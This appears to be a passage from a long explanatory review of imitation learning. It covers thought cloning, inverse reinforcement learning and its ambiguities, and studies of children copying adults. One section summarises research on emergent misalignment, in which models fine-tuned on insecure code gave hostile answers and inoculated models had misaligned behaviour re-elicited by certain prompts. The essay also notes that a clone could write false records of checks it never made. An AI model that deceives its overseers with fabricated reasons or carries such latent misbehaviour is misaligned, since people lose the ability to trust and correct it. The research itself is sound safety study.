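| Training on several levels of detail, instead of one | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Writing out a thought before each action in the test, instead of only naming the action | 16.9% | 18.5% |

These differences are modest compared with the variation between runs. Three runs of one OpenCUA model under the same conditions scored 26.2%, 23.9% and 23.1%, so the 1.6-point gain from writing out a thought during the test could easily be chance. Even if the gain is real, it is small, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from training on the reasons rather than producing them during the test. Keeping earlier thoughts in the model's history didn't help, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it introduced hallucinations that distracted the model.

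They did not compare the invented reasons with the annotators' own, so their results are evidence that the invented reasons are useful, but not that they are true. A sensible plan for inserting a table into a slide can help a model even if the person who inserted the table had a different plan.

It is also unclear how much such training has improved error correction. Wang and colleagues write that current agents, including the best, are still poor at recognizing their mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed agents off course in the middle of tasks they had previously completed. An agent passed if it got back to the state it was in before the disruption, so that replaying the rest of its original actions still finished the task. Agents rarely did this on their own, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers told them which state to restore.

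This suggests that agents can often undo an error but don't try to. But the test is designed to count only a return to the earlier state. OpenCUA's reasoning text mostly teaches a model to repair the damage from the current state, and an agent that did that could fail the test and still complete the task.

### The same code with a different reason

Researchers can test the effect of reasons more directly by keeping the actions fixed and changing only the reason. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 with language models that write code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats parts of it.

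In the main version, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. After fine-tuning on many such examples, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. The researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model to give such answers.

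In the control version, the assistant writes the same insecure code, but the user has asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that a request for teaching material explains the insecure code without malice, while the same code without the request looks like the work of someone who wants to harm the user.

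The same ambiguity can arise in the accounts office when the clerk knowingly pays a forged invoice. He may be working with the thief, or the manager may have asked him to test whether the bank notices. He makes the same click in both cases, but a clone that treats the click as evidence about his character could learn very different things from it.

The results are less clear in other models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one large open model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate it in 12 open models, which found consistent misalignment in only two. In another study it cites, the rate of misaligned answers stayed well below 1%, and the teaching version was worse than the untrained model but better than the version with no explanation. The 2026 paper's own measurements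 didn't rank the two versions consistently. The evidence that a stated reason can prevent broad misalignment is therefore good for a few large models and weak for the rest.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the idea behind the control into a training method. They train the model on examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

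In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish examples included the instruction. The model later reliably answered in French.

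With the insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant," which greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. Telling the model that its code often has subtle errors also worked. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not work, so the method depends on what the instruction means, not just on including one.

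Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. When training raises the probability p of a recorded answer, the push on the model's score for that answer is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.99 if the model gives the answer a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 if an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, so there is much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), supports this account. It reports that instructions that draw out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards.

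But the behaviour doesn't disappear. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models gave misaligned answers again when they received harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The original GPT-4.1 didn't do this. The teaching control had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. In GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

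Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back, as "You write secure code" did in Tan and colleagues' experiments. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that when the training instruction contained an invented word, a negated version of the instruction often brought back the misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt restores more of the behaviour when the model's internal representation of it is closer to that of the training instruction.

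The reason stated in the demonstrations seems to affect what these models learn about how to behave in general, as Betley and colleagues proposed. But the models also seem to learn to behave badly in contexts that bear even a crude resemblance to the training examples. Because the stated reason accompanied the bad behaviour in every example, it has become a nuisance variable like the brake light.

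In all of these experiments the reason was part of the input, but a clone trained as in Thought Cloning or OpenCUA has to produce the reason itself. Dubiński and colleagues also tested this, by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented the wrong answers as a game. They trained some models on the answers alone and others on the same answers preceded by reasoning, which might explain that the user wants a wrong answer. When the training instruction was present, the models trained on answers alone gave misaligned answers to 6.3% of unrelated questions, compared with 3.1% for the models trained with reasoning.

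The reasoning therefore seems to have helped, but most of the improvement came before the researchers added any reasons to the training text. In an earlier run, which used answers from a model that hadn't reasoned first, the figure was 18.4%. The researchers suggest that part of that improvement may be due to format, because the answers without reasoning still contained empty reasoning markers.

### When the reason is wrong or out of reach

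Recorded reasons don't give a clone facts that it can't observe when it acts. Suppose the clerk thinks aloud in all 100 cases with a changed account number, and the clone learns his words perfectly. It still can't hear the phone calls. In about 60 of the 100 cases it will write "the supplier confirmed the new account", and it will then approve the invoice, just as the clerk did after saying those words. On average it pays exactly as many forged invoices as a sampling clone that learned no reasons. (Whether the clerk's performance is imitable depends on the clone's inputs, and a reason that the clone writes itself is not an input.)

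The new clone may be more dangerous, because each of those payments now comes with a written record of a confirmation that never happened. A manager checking the log would find nothing wrong. Stopping an agent when its thoughts include a plan to do something forbidden wouldn't help either, since paying a confirmed invoice is allowed.

The recorded reasons become much more useful if the manager later adds speech recognition, so that the clone receives the supplier's answer. If the clerk said "they never sent this" before each hold, the recorded reasons show which answer led to which decision.

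A reason invented by a model can cause the same trouble, even if the clerk said nothing. A model that sees a phone call followed by an approval will probably write that the supplier confirmed the details. That is a good guess, but training on it teaches the clone to claim knowledge it doesn't have. The model can also justify mistakes. If the clerk pays a credit note as though it were an ordinary invoice, the model may write that payment is due today. A check like OpenCUA's, which compares screenshots, can catch a click that opened the wrong menu, but it will probably miss a payment that went through without an error but broke a company rule.

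The reasons people give for their own actions can be wrong too. The clerk may open every supplier's file twice out of habit and, when asked, say that he is looking for last-minute changes. If he learns in the afternoon that an invoice was forged, he may honestly recall that the logo looked odd, although he held the invoice because of the phone call. A clone trained on that explanation would start inspecting logos. Hu and Clune acknowledge that thought cloning could reproduce people's "false yet persuasive rationalizations". Having the clerk think aloud as he works avoids hindsight, but he may not know what made him suspicious, and talking may change how he works.

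The engineers can check some reasons by experiment. If the clerk says he phones because the account number has changed, they can show him two invoices that differ only in the account number and see whether he phones only about the one with the changed number. They can also test the clone by changing its written reason and seeing whether its action changes, as Hu and Clune did with the solver's thoughts.

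The clone's developers can also use the clerk's reasons without training on them. They can search his comments for facts missing from the clone's inputs, such as "They've confirmed the new account", which he learned on a call. At the steps where such facts appear, they can replace his decision with "ask the clerk". Invented reasons are much less useful for this search, because the model that wrote them couldn't hear the calls either.

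## Inferring the goal from the same traces

Even if the clerk says nothing while he works, the engineers can try to work out what he is aiming at. Most people who watched him phone suppliers about changed account numbers would guess that he wants to avoid paying thieves, and they could then protect the company's money in ways he never used. Goal inference tries to do the same by computer. Its main technical form, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses an older method. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. It has four steps:

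1. Describe the task as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action.
2. Assume some rule for how the demonstrator's actions depend on his reward function, for example that he usually takes the best action.
3. Search for a reward function under which the recorded actions are likely.
4. Compute a policy that earns a high total of that reward, and let it do the task.

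Unlike cloning, goal inference needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a theory of how the demonstrator makes decisions. Most of its difficulties come from getting one of these wrong.

### A photocopier in the corridor

Suppose a porter steers a post trolley by remote control along a corridor three squares wide and five squares long. She always starts in the middle row at one end and drives straight to the mailroom at the other, which takes four moves. Her reward function gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 1 for each move, so the straight route scores 6. A trip ends after 10 moves even if the trolley hasn't arrived.

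One morning, a photocopier blocks the third square of the middle row. A clone that receives only the trolley's position has learned to move forward from every square in that row. It drives up to the photocopier and keeps trying to move forward from the same square until the trip ends, scoring −10. A clone that can detect the photocopier might do anything, because the traces contained no photocopier. A planning program with the porter's reward function and an up-to-date map compares the possible routes and drives round the photocopier in six moves, scoring 4.

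This works only if the inferred reward is right. Suppose the inference had added a penalty of 10 for every move that ends outside the middle row. The straight route would still score 6 and beat every other route, so this reward would fit the traces just as well. But three moves of the detour end outside the middle row, so the detour would score −26. The planning program would therefore wait in front of the photocopier, which scores −10, instead of taking the detour.

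### The maximum-entropy model

The second step needs a rule that allows for imperfect demonstrators. A widely used one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If R(τ) is the total reward along a trace τ, the probability of that trace is

P(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Traces with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Before the photocopier arrived, any one six-move route to the mailroom scored 2 points less than the straight route, so the model makes it about one-seventh as likely.

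A trace's total reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of moves or the miles driven on motorways. The program adjusts the weights until the model's predicted average feature counts match the averages in the recorded traces. Many probability distributions would match these averages, and the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

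Matching the features can be enough for good performance even if the weights are wrong. If the demonstrator's real reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a policy with the same average feature counts earns the same average reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) had already shown that a system can come close to an expert's performance, measured by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function.

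Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They assumed that the drivers' preferences about roads and turns did not depend on the destination, so they could fit one set of weights to all the trips. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 new trips. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected time and 77.7% for the best rival method of inferring rewards. This is good evidence that the drivers cared about more than time, but it measures only how well the model predicts routes, since nobody tested the model's routes by driving them.

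The formula is exact only if every action has just one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp R(τ) by the probabilities of the outcomes in the trace and assume that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a clerk receives an invoice with a changed account number. Paying it at once is worth 3 points if it is genuine and −3 if it is forged, 60% of such invoices are genuine, and phoning first is worth 1 point. Paying at once is worth 0.6 points on average, so phoning is better. But the approximation averages the exponentials, giving 0.6e³ + 0.4e⁻³, or about 12.1, for paying at once and e¹, or about 2.7, for phoning. It therefore predicts that the clerk will pay at once 82% of the time. If he always phones, the method can fit his behaviour only by adding a false extra reward for phoning. A later version, maximum causal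 entropy, avoids this by averaging over outcomes before it compares the actions.

### Rewards that fit the same traces

A reward function of zero makes every action equally good, so any recorded behaviour is optimal under it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, which always includes zero. Early methods chose the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but choosing the widest margin is a convention and doesn't make the chosen reward more likely to be correct.

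The maximum-entropy model rules out a reward of zero, because under that reward it predicts that the porter would take all routes equally often, which doesn't match the traces. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) makes this point against the common impression that rewards can never be identified. How much the traces reveal therefore depends on the assumed link between reward and behaviour, but some ambiguity remains under all the usual assumptions.

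One source of it is reward shaping, also called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come. Along any trace, the Φ of each state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except the Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The best policy stays the same.

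For example, suppose opening a supplier's file adds 9 points to the clerk's reward and leaving it at the next step subtracts 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0), so the clerk would act exactly as before.

Different rewards for the possible outcomes of one action can also lead to the same behavior. Suppose a clerk with no telephone pays every invoice with a changed account number, and 60% of these invoices are genuine. He may value paying a genuine invoice at 5 points and a forged one at −5, or a genuine one at −1 and a forged one at 4. Paying is worth 1 point on average in both cases, so we can't tell from his actions whether he is a reluctant victim of fraud or an accomplice.

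The original clerk's goal is also ambiguous in more ordinary ways. Suppose his 1,000 traces contain no duplicate bills. Each of these goals then fits his decisions about changed account numbers:

| Goal | A confirmed supplier sends the same bill twice | New software verifies account owners |
|---|---|---|
| Pay what the company owes, once | Holds the second bill | Stops phoning |
| Pay every bill from a confirmed supplier | Pays both | Stops phoning |
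| Phone about every new number and follow the answer | Pays both | Keeps phoning |

Details of how a person acts can sometimes distinguish such goals. In an example from *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019), a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the box in storage, or it may have been in the way of the bowl. The researchers compare the box's path with the shortest path that would have served each purpose. In their model, the probability of a path given a goal falls exponentially with the effort wasted relative to that shortest path.

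Suppose moving the box 10 centimetres takes one unit of effort, and she carries it 50 centimetres, the shortest distance to storage, when 10 would have cleared the way. She wasted four units if she only meant to clear the way, and none if she meant to store the box. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, storage is now e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. If the storage area had been 10 centimetres away and she had stopped there, her path would not have shown which goal she had. On 96 videos from a mock-up kitchen, this reasoning improved the success rate by more than 20%, and a robot in a real kitchen then reproduced the inferred goals.

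Huang and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is trying to make her goal clear. That is reasonable for someone teaching a robot, but the clerk is only trying to finish his invoices.

### Ambiguities that a new environment exposes

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which ambiguities matter. They study three models of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator always takes a best action. A noisily rational one takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. The third model is maximum causal entropy.

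For the noisily rational and maximum-causal-entropy models, the only changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same are shaping and moving reward between outcomes. Neither changes the ranking of policies in the recorded environment, so a system with any of the rewards that fit will prefer the same policies there as the demonstrator would.

Traces reveal less about the goal under the optimal model. They identify the best policies but usually not how the others rank. If the clerk always phones, the traces don't show whether holding the invoice would have been nearly as good or disastrous, and the system needs that information when the phone lines are down.

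All three models lose their guarantees when the environment changes. If the discount factor or the probabilities of outcomes differ at all from those in the recordings, the rewards that fit the traces include pairs that disagree as much as any two rewards can. One example is a slippery grid on which a move to the right also has an equal chance of ending diagonally up or down to the right. Two reward functions can both favour moving right on that grid, but when the floor is no longer slippery, one favours right and the other left.

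The accounts examples fail in the same way. If 90% of the invoices with changed account numbers are forged, paying is worth −4 points to the victim and 3.5 to the accomplice, so the victim stops paying and the accomplice continues. If a system plans with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the supplier's-file bonus comes to 9 − 9.5 = −0.5. A bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000 fit the traces just as well, and would make the result −500, enough to stop the system opening any file.

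These worst cases show that some rewards that fit the traces are bad, not that an algorithm will choose one. A preference for simple or modest rewards would exclude bonuses of 9,000 points for opening files. But engineers choose goal inference largely because they expect circumstances to change, as in the photocopier example, and the traces alone provide the weakest guarantees in those cases.

More varied recordings help identify the goal. Under a model that rewards some randomness in behavior, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations of the same goal under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. The manager could tell the victim from the accomplice by watching the clerk in an office with a different rate of fraud.

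### When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

That remedy assumes that the engineers know how the clerk turns his goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if they don't. Their argument has four premises:

1. Observation can reveal at most a person's policy, meaning what he would do in every situation.
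2. The policy comes from a reward function and a decision procedure, and nobody can observe either.
3. Every policy fits many combinations of reward and procedure, including absurd ones.
4. Some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as any combination that fits.

It follows that neither observation nor a preference for simple explanations can pick out the person's real reward function. To establish the third premise, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd combinations that work for any policy at all:

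| Assumed decision procedure | Reward that fits | What a competent system does with that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the clerk does, 0 for anything else | Copies the clerk, including his mistakes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the clerk does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the clerk does |
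| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

Any realistic account of the clerk has an opposite that fits his behaviour equally well. If he wants to keep money from thieves and is fairly good at it, his behaviour also fits a man who wants thieves to have the money and is correspondingly bad at getting it to them. Watching him in more offices won't show which account is right, because the two men would act alike in every one.

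The fourth premise is the surprising one, since scientists normally use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination. Running the procedure on the reward produces the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd combinations is the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to that minimum. Reversing the signs also takes only about a line, so the combination in which the clerk wants thieves to be paid is about as simple as the one in which the clerk doesn't.

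They also argue that a realistic account is considerably more complicated, because it has to specify how strongly each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a realistic account is more complicated is a conjecture, and the definition of simplicity depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't be used to tell a goal from its opposite.

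The possible shortfall in reward is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a system follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Since every reward function is compatible with the clerk's behaviour, the traces can't rule that one out.

The argument shows that inferring a goal requires assumptions that don't come from behaviour, but not that good assumptions are hard to find. A reasonable manager wouldn't consider the theory that her clerk is a perfectly incompetent accomplice, and people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and how people go wrong, which they call normative assumptions. A program has these assumptions only if someone puts them in or it learns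 them from other evidence about people.

### Where the assumptions can come from

The simplest assumption is noisy rationality, that people take better actions more often than worse ones. It excludes the anti-rational clerk and, if β is well above zero, the indifferent one. But people also repeat the same mistakes, which noisy rationality treats as preferences. Researchers have therefore built models of particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, but each model helps only with the bias it describes.

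Engineers could also learn how a person errs. If the manager gives the clerk practice invoices and tells him exactly what counts as success, the engineers can infer his decision procedure from his departures from the best decisions, then use it to interpret his ordinary work. This requires tasks with a known goal and mistakes that carry over from practice to real invoices. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a method that learns the biases and the reward function in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that the method faced significant practical challenges. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to learning both at once from ordinary behaviour. One way around it is to start from noisy rationality and adjust the procedure to fit the data, which they call a promising first try.

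The most direct remedy is to use evidence beyond the recorded work. The manager can say that thieves mustn't be paid, correct the clerk when he errs, or compare two outcomes and choose one. Interpreting this evidence also requires an assumption, because her statements are behaviour too, and an anti-rational manager would say the opposite of what she meant. But it is much safer to assume that people usually mean what they say about fraud than that a clerk's every click is sensible. Such evidence still has limits, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

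### How wrong the assumptions can be

No assumption about human decisions will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference tolerates. Skalse and Abate give precise conditions for when it tolerates error. An inference that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes noisy rationality still ranks all policies correctly with the wrong value of β, but not if the demonstrator departs from the model in any other way. The maximum-causal-entropy model similarly tolerates a wrong value for how much the demonstrator likes randomness.

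If the engineers need only the best policy rather than the full ranking, the noisily rational model can be much less accurate. It still identifies the best policy whenever the demonstrator's most likely action is the best one in every situation, whatever the exact probabilities. But a clone that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action also succeeds in those cases. So in the recorded environment, with unlimited data, this kind of goal inference removes the same mistakes as running the clone at a low temperature.

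With any of the three models, even a slight error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of outcomes can leave the inferred reward wrong by at least half of the maximum possible amount. Suppose the clerk phones suppliers because 40% of changed account numbers are fraudulent, but the engineers' model of the task puts the figure at 1%. A call is worth making if the chance of fraud times the harm from a forged payment outweighs the trouble of calling. His calls therefore make sense at the true rate if a forged payment is at least 2.5 times as bad as a call, but at the engineers' rate it has to be at least 100 times as bad. A system with a reward inferred from the 1% rate would spend far too much effort on fraud. Alternatively, the inferred reward might treat talking to suppliers as something the clerk values for its own sake.

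Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They note that this result is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. The sensitivity to discounting is harder to dismiss, because the standard models all assume a fixed discount factor, and people's preferences between sooner and later rewards don't fit any fixed factor very well.

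### Causal confusion in an inferred reward

Goal inference offers some protection against the brake-light problem. In the earlier example, the light is on for about 10% of the recorded steps, so a method that matches features has to find a policy that has the light on for the same share of steps when it drives. A policy that waits for the light before braking never turns it on, so it immediately fails to match. Detecting this requires a simulator or a good model of traffic. Cloning would miss the failure even with one, because it never runs the policy during training.

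The reward can still depend on a nuisance variable. Suppose one clerk handles the first screen in the accounts program and another handles the second. The engineers infer a goal from the second clerk alone, who released payment exactly when the "processed" banner appeared. A reward of 1 for releasing a payment with the banner and −1 for releasing one without it fits his actions perfectly. The engineers then let the system control both screens. Because approving an invoice on the first screen produces the banner, the system approves and pays all 1,000 invoices, including the 50 bad ones. A clone that relied on the banner would pay only the few bad invoices that it had approved by mistake.

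Planning makes the confusion worse here because the system itself creates the misleading sign. If the engineers instead infer one goal from a clerk who worked both screens, his 50 refusals on the first screen are evidence against this reward, because under it each refusal would have lost him a point for no reason. Goal inference has to explain a whole trace with one goal, so it can reveal a confusion that step-by-step prediction would leave in place.

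In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of failure in learned rewards. The rewards predicted held-out data well, but policies that maximized them often did badly at the task. Irrelevant features, noisy preference data and missing information made the problem worse, and optimization pushed the policies into situations where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. The results are direct evidence that learned rewards can be causally confused. They are only indirect evidence of how often this would happen with rewards inferred from traces, because the study used preferences between pairs of behaviours, not demonstrations.

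### The copycat shortcut

Goal inference mostly avoids the copycat shortcut because a planner chooses actions for their consequences. If the inferred goal is to find an invoice in a long statement, the system stops pressing Page Down when it reaches the invoice, no matter how many times it has pressed the key.

A weaker form of the copycat problem can return as a preference for steadiness. In the traffic-light trace, the driver brakes for 60 steps and then presses the throttle for 40. Suppose the reward gives one point for each step of movement and subtracts c points for each change of pedal. The driver gave up c points to gain 40, so if she acts optimally, c can't be more than 40. That single change, which a copycat clone can get wrong with little effect on its overall error, is the best evidence here of what she wants. But it sets only an upper limit on c. If the engineers choose c = 20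 and the next green light lasts only 10 steps, the system will stay stopped.

### Mistakes and habits

Scattered slips do less damage to goal inference than to a clone that samples its actions, because a noisily rational model allows for occasional errors. The larger advantage is that one goal applies to many situations. If the clerk slips on the only invoice in euros, the clone's only example of a euro invoice is wrong, but a goal inferred from the other 999 invoices can still lead to the correct action. Planning from the inferred goal may also remove inefficient habits. If each action carries a small penalty and opening the supplier's file a second time changes nothing, a planner will open it once.

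Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the clerk pays ten credit notes in a row as though they were ordinary invoices, and the inference compares a theory in which holding a credit note is worth 2 points more than paying it with one in which paying is worth 2 points more. With β = 1, each payment is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the second theory, so all ten together are e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely. A clone would also pay future credit notes, but a planner may find faster ways to pay them than the clerk did.

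The outcome is different if the engineers allow only rewards based on what the company really owes. No such reward favours paying credit notes, so the inference has to treat the ten payments as errors, however unlikely ten such errors are. This result is correct, but it comes from the engineers' restriction, not from the traces. With the wrong restriction, the inference would mistake something the manager wanted for an error.

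### Unrecorded reasons

Goal inference has the same problem with the phone calls as cloning if the engineers assume that the clerk knew only what was on his screen. He approved 60 invoices and held 40 that looked the same because he knew more than the screen showed, but under a noisily rational model he appears almost indifferent. With β = 1, approving scores only log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher than holding. The system then takes the higher-scoring action every time, so it pays every forged invoice, just like a clone that always takes the most likely action.

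The engineers can avoid this by including the supplier's answer in their model as something the clerk heard but the system can't. They then need evidence from outside the traces, such as later complaints from suppliers or the manager's statement that paying a thief is much worse than paying late. With that evidence, the inference can explain the approvals and holds as sensible responses to different answers. The planner still can't tell which invoices are forged, but it can account for that uncertainty by holding all 100 and asking for help, which a cloned system never learns to do.

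## Experiments that compare copying with goal inference

To study whether people copy actions or infer goals, psychologists have let children watch someone act and then handed them the same objects. Engineers have since compared the two approaches in robots, language models and a computer game, but seldom gave both equal resources.

### Infants, children and chimpanzees

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-old infants an adult who tried and failed to do things with toys, such as pull apart a small dumbbell. The adult's hand kept slipping off the end. The infants usually pulled the dumbbell apart instead of copying the slip, and did so about as often as infants who had seen an adult succeed. When a mechanical device made the same slipping movements, infants seldom pulled the dumbbell apart. Meltzoff concluded that infants of this age understand what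 a person is trying to do.

Later work with the same method found a similar result at 18 months but not at 12. It is less certain that the infants were inferring a goal, because Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) found that infants did about as well when the demonstration only drew attention to how the parts fitted together, without anyone trying and failing. Infants can partly tell what to do with a toy that comes apart from the toy itself, so they can complete the act without inferring anyone's goal.

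*Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) kept the action the same and changed the circumstances. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the others used their hands. Gergely and colleagues argue that infants expect people to act efficiently, so they infer that an adult with free hands must have a reason to use her forehead, but if she is holding a blanket, they attribute the method to her hands being busy.

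The test is well designed because an infant who simply copied the action would behave the same way in both cases. But it included only 27 infants, and the blanket may have mattered for other reasons. Bekkering later co-wrote a paper arguing that infants lean on their hands to bend forward, so they copy more readily when the adult's hands are also on the table. Beisert and colleagues (2012) found that infants copied the forehead action more often once they had got used to the blanket, which suggests it had distracted them.

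Horner and Whiten (2005) gave young chimpanzees and children aged three and four a puzzle box with a reward inside. A person first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, and then used the stick to get the reward through a hole in the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step was useless, they tended to skip it. The children copied both steps with either box.

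Psychologists call this overimitation. Other researchers have reproduced it many times, and adults do it too. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children kept copying useless steps even when told to do only what was necessary. They concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. Another explanation is that children think the extra step is part of the proper way to do the task, and some do object when a puppet leaves it out. If the clerk opens every supplier's file twice, a new employee might copy him for either reason.

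### Kitchen videos with unintended results

Machines that learn from demonstrations must also determine which parts matter. In a 2019 kitchen study on inferring goals from the paths of objects, Huang and colleagues designed the videos to be misleading. The demonstrators cooked soup or spam, and a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box blocked one of the steps. In half of the 24 tasks, the goal included putting that object in a new place, while in the other half the demonstrator only had to move it out of the way.

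A method succeeded if the goal it extracted from the video exactly matched the goal the demonstrator had been given:

| What the method treats as the goal | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Everything true in the last frame | 0% |
| The prediction of a recurrent neural network | 17% |
| Every result the person achieved, except steps towards later ones | 24% |
| The likeliest goal given the start and end of each step | 26% |
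| Results that the person achieved by an efficient path | 29% |
| The same, after considering whether the object was in the way | 47% |

The methods in the last two rows both check whether the path was efficient. They differ only in that the last one also allows for the possibility that the person moved the object to clear a path. This addition raised the share of exact matches from 29% to 47%, so even the best method was wrong about more than half of the goals.

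The study is good evidence for one way of inferring goals, but it doesn't compare goal inference with cloning, because every method in the table tries to recognize a goal. The neural network was also at a disadvantage because it had fewer than 50 videos to learn from. In a demonstration in a real kitchen, a robot given the inferred goal left the sugar box alone because it was already out of the way. A clone that repeated the person's movements would have moved it. But the researchers report this test only as an example and give no success rate.

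### Learning a reward from example answers

Language models allow a more direct comparison. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is behavioural cloning on example answers. Several groups have used the same kind of examples to learn a reward and then trained the model to maximise that reward.

These methods usually let the model write new answers and learn from their scores. The model therefore gets extra training and computation, and sometimes extra prompts or help from another model. Any of these could improve the model, even if the learned reward contains nothing that SFT missed.

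Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use a procedure with four steps:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Have the clone write its own answers to the prompts.
3. Train a reward model to score each demonstration above the clone's answer to the same prompt.
4. Train the clone to earn a higher reward, then repeat from step 2 with the improved model.

For a prompt x, a demonstration y and the model's own answer y′, the reward model r minimizes

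−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in score into a probability. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the demonstration scores 2 points more. The method needs no human comparisons because it assumes that the demonstration is always better. That assumption becomes less reliable as the model improves.

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarize posts by copying 10,000 example summaries written by a model nearly seven times its size. GPT-4 judged the smaller model's summaries better than the larger model's 24% of the time. Training on the learned reward raised this to 33%. But the larger model had already been trained on human preferences, which made its summaries unusually good evidence of what people like, so the result doesn't show how much the method could learn from ordinary human writing.

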